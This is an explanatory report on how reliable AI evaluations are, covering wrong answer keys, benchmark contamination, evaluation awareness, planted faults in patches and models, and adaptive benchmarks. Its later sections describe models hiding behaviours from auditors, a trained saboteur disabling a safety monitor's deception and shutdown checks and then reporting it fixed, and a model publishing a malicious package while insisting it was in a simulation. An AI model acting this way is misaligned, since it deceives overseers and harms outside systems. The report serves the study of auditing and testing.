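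Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the evidence that strong models make the same mistakes. When a label is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so these models appear to share an error. If two judges are each right 95% of the time, their real errors are independent, and 3% of the labels are wrong, their recorded errors will have a correlation of 0.33. If the judges are instead right 97% of the time and 5% of the labels are wrong, the correlation rises to 0.59, slightly above the 0.56 for the three strong judges.

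Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they used the ten weaker judges in their main panel, which made so many real errors that a few false ones could hardly affect the result. They also say that their experiment doesn't identify why strong judges' errors are so alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause of its results. Strong models probably do share some real errors, since they learn from much of the same material, but nobody can tell how many without checking the labels of the items they all "fail".

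Evaluators usually recheck an answer only when it was marked wrong, so their corrections can only raise the score. A fairer check takes random samples of both passes and failures. Suppose a grader passes 800 of 1,000 answers, and careful checking suggests that 10% of the passes are wrong and 20% of the failures are right. The model then gave about 760 right answers, so its score of 80% was only four points too high. But the grader accepted about 80 of the roughly 240 wrong answers, so the benchmark missed a third of the failures it triggered.

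## Do tests still work once models have learned from them or recognise them?

Even with good items and an accurate grader, a score can mislead if the model has learned from the test or can tell the test from real use. *Contamination* means the model's training data contained the test's items. Developers can also train a model on the same kind of task without using those items. And a model may recognise a test while taking it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. These three effects distort scores in different ways, though people often confuse them, and keeping the items secret prevents only contamination.

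| Effect | What a good score may mean | How to detect it | Does secrecy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model remembers the answers | Compare old items with fresh or reworded ones | Yes, until the items leak |
| Training towards the format | The model is good at tasks in this form | Give it the same tasks in another form | No |
| Evaluation awareness | The model behaves well when it recognises a test | Change the signs of a test and compare behaviour | No |

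### When the model has seen the items

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark's items and would get 60% of the others right. It would score 80%, 20 points more than on new questions. Memorised items also can't reveal failures, so contamination effectively shrinks the test suite. In the earlier example, 200 tests had a 97% chance of revealing a failure that affected 2% of inputs. If the model has memorised 150 of them, the other 50 have only a 60% chance of revealing it.

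Developers can search their training data for text from a benchmark. Qwen2.5-Coder's team, for example, removed material from the programming model's training data if it shared a run of ten words or symbols with important test sets (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*). A search like this can miss a reworded copy, and outsiders usually don't have the training data. Suspicious successes are another sign that a model has seen a test. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

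Evaluators can estimate the size of the effect by comparing results on old and new test items. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites LiveBench as a benchmark that limits contamination by drawing on recent sources. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a system that automatically collects programming tasks for the same purpose.

New items may be harder, though. One way to allow for this is to also test a model that finished training before the old items were published. Suppose a recent model scores 80% on the old items and 65% on the new ones, while the earlier model scores 50% and 45%. The earlier model can't have memorised either set, so its five-point drop suggests that the new items are a little harder. About ten points of the recent model's 15-point drop could then be due to contamination.

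Guan and colleagues instead rewrote the programs in four existing benchmarks without changing what the programs do. In these benchmarks, models predict what a short program returns or translate it into another language. For example, the researchers renamed a variable from `lists` to `var1` and wrote `7 - 2` instead of `5`. All ten models did worse overall, by up to 40%. In one case, GPT-4o mini correctly answered that a program would return a list of four numbers, but after the researchers renamed the variable, it answered with only the first number. DeepSeek V3 answered correctly both times.

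The drop doesn't measure only contamination. The name `lists` is a useful clue even to a model that has never seen the program, and `7 - 2` adds a step of arithmetic. To isolate the effect of memory, Guan and colleagues trained a model on the original items. This had a moderate effect on its scores on the rewritten benchmarks, which remained useful for evaluating it. Rewording therefore seems to remove much, but not all, of the advantage of having seen an item. The models in this experiment are far behind today's best, which may cope better with rewording whether or not they have seen the originals.

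### When training resembles the test

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without using any of the benchmark's items. SWE-bench tasks all start from a formal bug report. Public code contains a huge number of fixed bugs, which a developer can turn into similar tasks and use to train a model. The model gets better at this kind of task, much as Beizer's programmers learned to avoid the bugs that their tests kept catching. The score is genuine in the sense that the model would do equally well on new tasks in the same form, but it may do worse when a user describes a bug in one vague sentence.

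Keeping the test set secret doesn't help here, because the developer only needs to know what the tasks look like. New items in the same form won't expose the problem either. Akhtar and colleagues had too few private benchmarks to show how much secrecy helps in practice. The software around a model can fit a test in the same way. According to *SWE-rebench*, developers often tune the prompts and tools of coding agents on parts of SWE-bench, which can accidentally fit them to that benchmark's peculiarities.

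To detect this effect, evaluators have to keep the task the same and change its form. Microsoft's *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) studied how developers write to a popular coding assistant, then rewrote the formal bug reports from three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, in that style. It concluded that the original public benchmarks overestimated some models' abilities by more than 50%. For an internal benchmark of C# programming tasks, the overestimate was roughly 10% to 16%.

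Models are unlikely to have seen the internal tasks, so contamination probably doesn't explain the 10% to 16% overestimate on them. Some of it may come from models' familiarity with formal bug reports, but realistic requests may also leave out details that would help any programmer. We would expect a larger overestimate on public benchmarks if contamination added to these effects, and that is what was found. However, the benchmarks cover different programming languages and the 50% figure applies only to some models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

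Developers can reduce the problem by keeping training and testing apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, says that the company's alignment evaluations share no tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, except where marked. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publication to clarify, among other things, which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Such statements make a score easier to interpret, though outsiders have to take them on trust.

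Training on graded tasks might also teach a model to expect a grader. Anthropic looks for training episodes in which the model reasons about a grader that the prompt never mentioned. Mythos 5.1 did this in most of the long coding tasks at the start of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for successful work. The rate stayed roughly constant after that, so this stage doesn't seem to have created the habit. Anthropic believes in most of these cases the model wasn't exploiting the grader.

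### Can models recognise a test?

Needham and colleagues (2025) made an early systematic study of how models distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites them for the term "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports other researchers' finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. Measured rates of awareness differ enormously, mainly because researchers measure different things.

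When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it recognised 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts from two private OpenAI evaluations, so keeping them private made almost no difference to recognition. When nobody asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test much less often, in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly working against its developers or users), 1.2% of tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations.

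Heidari and colleagues compared the internal activity of six open models on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an AI evaluator, and used the difference within each model as a detector. They then tried the detector on real conversations and on items from MASK, a test of honesty. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it picks out the test item when given one random test item and one random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the best layer of each model, the AUROC was above 0.7.

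However, the models rarely wrote anything about a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2% showed clear awareness. Heidari and colleagues also found little connection between the internal signal for a prompt and what the model wrote, with correlations below 0.19. But so few answers mentioned a test that the correlation couldn't have been high. Even a perfect match would have produced a correlation of only about 0.4 for the model that mentioned tests most often, in 6.1% of its answers.

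The internal signal may be stronger in larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, similar detectors worked better on the larger ones. "Predictably" is too strong for this result. Alibaba's Qwen models didn't follow the trend, and the researchers left them out of it because they suspected contamination had caused the unusual results. They also used the best layer of each model, which gives larger models more chances of a high score by luck because they usually have more layers. Larger models also don't necessarily mention tests more often. The largest model that Heidari and colleagues studied, with 49 billion parameters, did so least, in 0.17% of its answers.

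Developers' reports from 2026 don't show a steady rise in test awareness either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, reports some awareness in about 6% of audit transcripts, substantially more than for earlier models. In these audits, another model puts Claude into simulated situations and probes for bad behaviour. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned tests about as often as previous models had. Unspoken awareness can be more common. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, analysis of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it in about 29% of test transcripts.

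OpenAI tracks a broader category, "metagaming", which includes reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. GPT-5.2 did this in 29% of its SWE-bench transcripts, though it never mentioned an alignment test in them. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model was more aware of tests, because models also reason this way about training. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", which made the two hard to separate.

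### Does recognition change behaviour?

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to keep the task the same, change whether the model identifies it as a test, and compare its behaviour in the two cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases, but never when it recognises a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1.88% if it recognises 6% of the tests, and 1.42% if it recognises 29%. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.02%, and the tests will be almost useless. Sonnet 5 mostly mentioned tests in the most extreme scenarios, so tests of the most serious misbehaviour could lose much more power than the 6% average suggests.

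The measured effects of models recognising tests are so far small or uncertain. Anthropic wrote that evaluation awareness in Sonnet 5 had shown "only modest behavioral effects", but thought the trend worth watching closely. Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about tests seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. That finding comes from judging the model's transcripts, not from comparing its behaviour with and without signs of a test.

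Heidari and colleagues directly altered the internal activity of four models to make it more like their activity during a test. The models then mentioned tests more, and their average score for this rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, but the score doesn't measure whether the models became more honest. Large alterations also made some models give empty or garbled answers.

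Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain text, mostly on transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In some, the model seemed to think it was being tested, didn't say so, and behaved well. In others, it seemed to think the situation was fake and took an unauthorised action. If a model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real, a test will overstate how often it misbehaves in real use. Anthropic gives no rates for these patterns, and flagged transcripts aren't a representative sample, so we can't tell whether tests more often understate or overstate misbehaviour.

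Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often. That decision is reasonable if nobody has measured how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, since good results could then mean very little.

### Testing on real conversations

One response is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues did this by having a new model continue real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Anthropic similarly found that Sonnet 5 could distinguish fully invented scenarios from real sessions but, by some measures, couldn't do so when the scenarios came from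 real sessions.

Realistic tests also make training towards the format less of a problem, because a model that gets better at conversations like these also gets better at what people use it for. Contamination is still possible, because OpenAI took the conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models. It would have to keep the sampled conversations out of training.

Across 20 categories of misbehaviour and three model releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some categories are far more common than others, so it can be high even if each forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories,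 and in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its better results where rates changed are useful because developers mostly need warning of changes, but they can't know beforehand which rates will change.

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT's environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They believe much of the difference came from using a separate system to generate the replies, which they have since corrected.

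Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI later included forecasts covering its internal use in the GPT-5.6 system card, alongside those for ChatGPT.

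Outside evaluators generally can't run such tests because companies keep users' conversations private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, whose public conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI data. They were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

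Even OpenAI's own data covers only part of how people use its models. The ChatGPT forecasts left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. What users ask also changes over time, and OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.4 system card that its results reflected a particular moment. A new model may also have abilities that users didn't have access to in the old conversations.

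Ordinary conversations also rarely contain the extreme situations that alignment tests create, so Williams and colleagues still recommend separate tests for rare and severe failures. Anthropic combines the two approaches by starting some of its audits from real sessions. It does so sparingly, because the audit could fit one situation too closely and because a transcript written by one model is unusual input for another.

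## Can planted faults show what an AI evaluation misses?

A sample of real conversations will probably miss rare failures. Evaluators who plant failures know what there is to find, so they can count the misses, as software testers do in mutation analysis. They can plant mistakes in answers and see how many the grader accepts, which measures $d$, the chance that the grader notices a failure. They can also train a bad habit into a model and see whether auditors discover it. This tests the whole evaluation, because the auditors have to trigger the behaviour and then recognise it.

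### Planting wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a good place to try planted answers, because its tests are known to accept some faulty patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for its 500 tasks. They first had GPT-5 write more tests based on the bug report, the developer's patch and the original tests. GPT-5 then looked for checks that only the developer's patch would pass, such as those requiring the exact wording of an error message, and loosened them. Next, a program traced which nearby lines of code affect the patched lines or depend on them. GPT-5 wrote further tests for any of those lines that no test had run.

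A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so Yu and colleagues then planted faults. For each task, the model wrote up to two patches that were wrong but passed the existing tests. One task involved astropy, a software library for astronomers, and a type of data file in which "NO" marks a missing value. Astropy was supposed to accept the word in any mix of capital and lowercase letters. The planted patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests covered only the first two spellings.

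Three language models voted on whether each planted patch was relevant to the task and behaved differently from the developer's patch. On a sample of 100 patches, their verdict agreed with human judgement 98% of the time. GPT-5 wrote new tests to reject wrong patches that had passed the expanded tests, and loosened tests that had rejected correct patches. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task, far less than the cost of the 40 hours that maintainers spend on each FrontierCode task.

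In the paper's main example, the task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable (a named piece of text that programs can read). The developer's patch converts the password to text first. AI agents wrote 25 patches that left out this step, and all 25 passed because the original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. These patches fail if someone has entered the password as a number, such as 123456.

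Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%). They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), which Yu and colleagues count as strengthened. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

GPT-5's first batch of tests strengthened 190 tasks, and the tests for unvisited lines raised the total to 198. The planted patches raised it to 251, so they account for only about a fifth of the strengthened tasks. That gain is still useful, because GPT-5 had already tried to test those tasks thoroughly and had missed something.

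The method found similar weaknesses in SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored 33 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified. It strengthened 97 of 150 tasks (64.7%), and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers drew the 150 tasks from those that at least one agent had passed. A task that every agent fails can't count as strengthened or lower anyone's score. But the result is good evidence that a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests.

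### Do the new tests demand too much?

Some of the rejected patches may have met all the task's requirements. Yu and colleagues summarise the Django task without mentioning passwords that aren't text. A careful programmer might handle them anyway, but it is debatable whether the 25 patches that didn't were wrong.

In a clearer example, pytest, a tool for running tests, crashed when it tried to display certain raw data. The developer's fix also cut the displayed text to 42 characters, which the bug report hadn't requested. GPT-5 wrote a test that failed any patch displaying more than 42 characters, even if it fixed the crash.

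Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found this kind of problem in 53 (10.6%). They corrected those tests before calculating their main results. When they instead left out the 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches (15.2% of the total), and scores fell by 11.2 points on average.

Some over-strict tests may remain after the corrections. Of the 53 corrected tasks, 45 still count as strengthened, and they account for 501 rejected patches, about 11 each, compared with about eight for the other strengthened tasks. The difference could be a coincidence, but tests that were still too strict would also produce it. The lower figure of 15% is therefore a safer estimate of the share of accepted patches that were wrong.

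Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, took more precautions. Their method, PROBE, also plants wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, and it keeps a new test only if the developer's patch passes and at least one planted patch fails. It then rewrites the developer's patch without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables, and discards any test that the rewritten patch fails. A language model also looks for tests tied to the developer's particular solution. These checks removed 23% of the tests, leaving 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The rewriting wouldn't have caught the pytest problem, though, because a rewritten patch would still cut the text to 42 characters.

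Li and colleagues report that 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) let at least one planted patch pass. Some of those patches may be harmless variations, and the method produced a usable test for only 211 tasks, so 42% is a better-supported figure for the share of tasks with a real gap. Two of the researchers examined 66 of the agents' patches that the new tests had rejected and found only one ambiguous case. With a sample of that size, the true share of doubtful rejections could still be as high as about 7%.

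Seven agents with the same original score appear in both studies. On average, they lost about 15 points under the SWE-ABS tests and seven under PROBE's. These are five of them:

| Agent | Original score | With SWE-ABS tests | With PROBE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
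| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| TRAE | 75.2% | 58.0% | 66.2% |

SWE-ABS may have found more wrong patches, rejected more valid ones, or both. The agent that fell from first place to fifth under SWE-ABS's tests stays ahead of the other six under PROBE's, so whether it loses first place depends on which new tests people use. Both studies found that the original scores were too high, but neither establishes which agent is best.

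PROBE provides evidence that the same tests catch both planted and natural mistakes in patches. Li and colleagues kept only tests that rejected a planted patch, and those tests also rejected 329 patches from ten real agents. In one Django task, an agent changed how the function `escape` formats text but did not update `urlize`, which relies on that format. PROBE had planted a fault in `urlize`, and the test that exposed it also exposed the agent's mistake.

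### How many faults are left?

Testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many natural ones remain, a method known as fault seeding. If a suite finds 40 of 50 planted faults and 20 natural ones, about five natural ones are left, provided that it catches both kinds at the same rate. In general, if the suite finds $s$ of $S$ planted faults and $n$ natural ones:

$$\text{natural faults left}\approx n\left(\frac{S}{s}-1\right)$$

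This estimate is rough even when both kinds of fault are equally easy to find. With only 50 planted faults, the suite's true detection rate could be between about 67% and 89%, which would leave two to ten natural faults undetected.

The estimate can be far off when some faults are easier to find than others, as the results for PROBE illustrate. Li and colleagues ran an older method called UTBoost on the same agents' patches. UTBoost rejected 129 patches, and PROBE rejected only 14 of those. If we treat the 129 as the planted faults, PROBE's detection rate is 11%. Since PROBE rejected 329 patches in all, the formula implies that about 3,000 of the roughly 3,850 patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. That is almost four in five, which is hard to believe. UTBoost and PROBE mostly catch different patches, so UTBoost's rejections are a poor basis for estimating how many wrong patches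 PROBE misses. Some of UTBoost's rejections may also be mistaken.

The estimate also depends on how the faults are planted. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,636 wrong solutions to 800 programming tasks to assess tests written by AI models. In its comparison of ways to plant faults, tests by seven models caught an average of 71.04% of the faults produced by simple rules, but only 39.81% of those written by an AI agent. If a suite with these detection rates had found 20 natural faults, the formula would give about eight remaining faults using the rule-based rate, and about 30 using the agent-based rate.

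The lower detection rate is partly due to selection, because Sun and colleagues kept the faults that most often escaped a model's tests. They wanted to tell models apart, and hard faults helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GLM-4.6 by less than two points on the rule-based faults and by 24 points on the agent's faults. But faults chosen for being hard to catch can't show what share of ordinary mistakes the tests would catch.

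### Planting behaviours in models

Planting a fault in a model means training it to misbehave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others invent citations about AI safety, or give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models are meant not to reveal these behaviours when asked, and the researchers made some harder to audit than others.

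An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best of 12 additional tools. With that tool, a helper model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the investigated model continues them outside the usual chat format.

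Success rates varied widely around these averages. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on the others. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

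Success also depended on the behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. This limits what auditors can gain by repeating an audit, because further runs add little to the first if the agent catches some models almost every time and others almost never. If every model instead had a 35.5% chance of being caught in each run, five runs would catch 89% of them.

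Sometimes the agent had good evidence and misread it. One planted behaviour was to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Another tool gave the agent summaries of test conversations that described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In terms of the power formula, the tests triggered the failure but the grader didn't recognise it.

AuditBench can't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. The agent worked from the premise that every model had one, and it had to submit ten guesses each time. In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is anything to find, and someone has to follow up every suspicion.

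### Blind audits

A blind exercise comes closer to a real audit, because the auditors don't know what the researchers have planted. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier blind exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. In another, auditors who could see only the models' outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming. People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason AuditBench uses an AI agent.

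In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included normal models. They prepared five models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

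He identified all five models correctly. He thought it more than 97% likely that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic, and gave each normal model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32, so the score alone isn't conclusive. The transcripts are more convincing. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It disabled the monitor's checks for deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, then reported that the service was fixed.

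The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts lost the evidence. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored nine out of ten for bad behaviour instead of two, the average would rise by less than 0.1. Bowman caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Any evaluation that reports only averages could miss rare failures in the same way.

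As the title says, the saboteurs were overt. The researchers hadn't trained them to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. But the exercise was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the two normal models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs stand out less. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the normal models had behaved as well as released ones.

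### Are planted behaviours coupled to natural ones?

The success rate on planted behaviours applies to a real audit only if the same methods are about as good at finding natural ones. Software researchers could check this for mutants because they had hundreds of real bugs to compare them with. Neither AuditBench nor the saboteur exercise included a similar comparison.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas natural behaviours may be more spread out. Researchers also tend to plant behaviours that they can describe in a sentence, and auditors are likely to think of the same ones. But the AuditBench researchers deliberately made some of their models harder to audit, and natural faults might not be so well hidden. We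 therefore don't know whether auditors would succeed more or less often with natural behaviours than with planted ones.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested one detection method on both planted and natural behaviours. The method briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on. It also detected two natural behaviours, Gemma 3's apparent distress in long conversations and Qwen3.6's false claims to have run code.

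For Qwen3.6, Kane and colleagues compared the false claims with lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model. When only 5% of the parameters could change, false claims reached 64% of their level without that limit, and the other two behaviours reached 0%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method finds planted and natural behaviours equally often. Kane and colleagues already knew about both natural behaviours, and they chose AuditBench models that displayed their planted behaviour clearly. They also didn't measure how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

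Audits can miss failures that nobody planted. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

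Anthropic had never tested models with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. The audits had missed this behaviour because they never created the situation in which it was common. The behaviour could also be hard to recognise when it occurred. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

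These incidents aren't a controlled comparison with the saboteur exercise, which involved different models and a different kind of misbehaviour. But the saboteurs misbehaved during ordinary coding work, which Anthropic's auditing agent could already imitate, so its success at finding them is little evidence that it can find failures that appear only in situations nobody has thought to test.

If an evaluation misses a planted fault, it has a definite gap, whether or not the fault resembles a natural one. Finding every planted fault is less informative until someone has measured how well finding planted faults predicts finding natural ones. Developers could start to measure this using failures they discover after a release. Before publishing the details, they could give the faulty model to auditors who haven't heard about the failure, mixed in with normal models and models that have planted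 behaviours. After enough of these exercises, they could see whether the audits that find more planted behaviours also find more natural ones.

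## Can tests rebuilt for each new model keep up?

Anthropic learned how readily Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions only after building a new exercise in response to the earlier incidents. Developers can also routinely build tests this way. In an *adaptive evaluation*, people or programs search for inputs on which the current model fails, and those inputs become the next test suite. They repeat the search when a better model arrives.

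Because testers search for failures again with each new model, the suite shouldn't become less able to find them, as a fixed one does. But its contents depend on which model they searched against, so scores from different years don't mean the same thing.

### People against models

An early large example is *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Online workers received a passage and one of these answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model would choose another. They saw the model's response at once and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

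One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement is correct, but the model answered "neither".

Whenever a statement fooled the model, at least two other people checked it. The test set for each round contained only confirmed failures. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the other statements from that round, and sent the workers back to fool it. These are the results for passages from Wikipedia, which all three rounds used:

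| Round | Statements the model seemed to get wrong | Confirmed errors | Average tries per passage | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

The model's error rate fell by more than half, while the time needed to find an error rose by about 70%. That increase is modest compared with the one in fuzzing, though three rounds are too few to show a trend. The table also shows that as the model improved, the share of apparent errors rejected on checking rose from 38% in the first round to 53% in the third. These were mistakes or doubtful judgements by the people testing the model.

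*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into an online platform with four tasks. In the hate speech task, trained analysts tried to fool a model over four rounds, and the researchers retrained it after each one. The later models were more accurate on every round's data. The last one also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so the retraining had taught the model more than the examples that had fooled it.

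### Throwing away the easy items

A cheaper method starts with an existing benchmark and removes the items that a chosen model, called the adversary, can easily solve. One well-known algorithm, AFLite, uses the adversary to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, discards the items that most classifiers get right, and repeats these steps until a round removes few items.

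In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried this with 18 adversaries on four benchmarks. On MNLI, another inference benchmark, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. No model scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, where guessing would get about 33%.

The filter made the benchmark harder but worse at ranking models. Most scores now fell between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's position. The order also depended on which adversary did the filtering. On the two benchmarks with more room for improvement, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the order was not consistent there either.

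### Is the new suite fair?

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, with 20 failures in common. If someone builds a new test suite from A's 100 failures, A will score 0% on it and B will score 80%, because B fails only the 20 shared questions.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial filtering mainly because a developer can top the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the adversary, even if it makes just as many. Filtering can also remove every question on a skill that the adversary has mastered, so the suite wouldn't reveal that another model lacked that skill.

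Phang and colleagues found the bias expected from this argument. When they filtered a benchmark with a model and then tested a version of the same model on it, that version nearly always fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

The same bias is visible in the results of Nie and colleagues. Workers wrote the first round against a model called BERT and the third against versions of a stronger one, RoBERTa. The researchers trained both models on almost the same data, including the first two rounds:

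| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, an ordinary benchmark | 86% | 91% |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 57% | 71% |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa | 33% | 20% |

RoBERTa did better than BERT on the ordinary benchmark but scored 13 points lower on the round written to defeat RoBERTa. BERT's 33% on that round is no better than guessing, so its higher score didn't come from understanding the passages.

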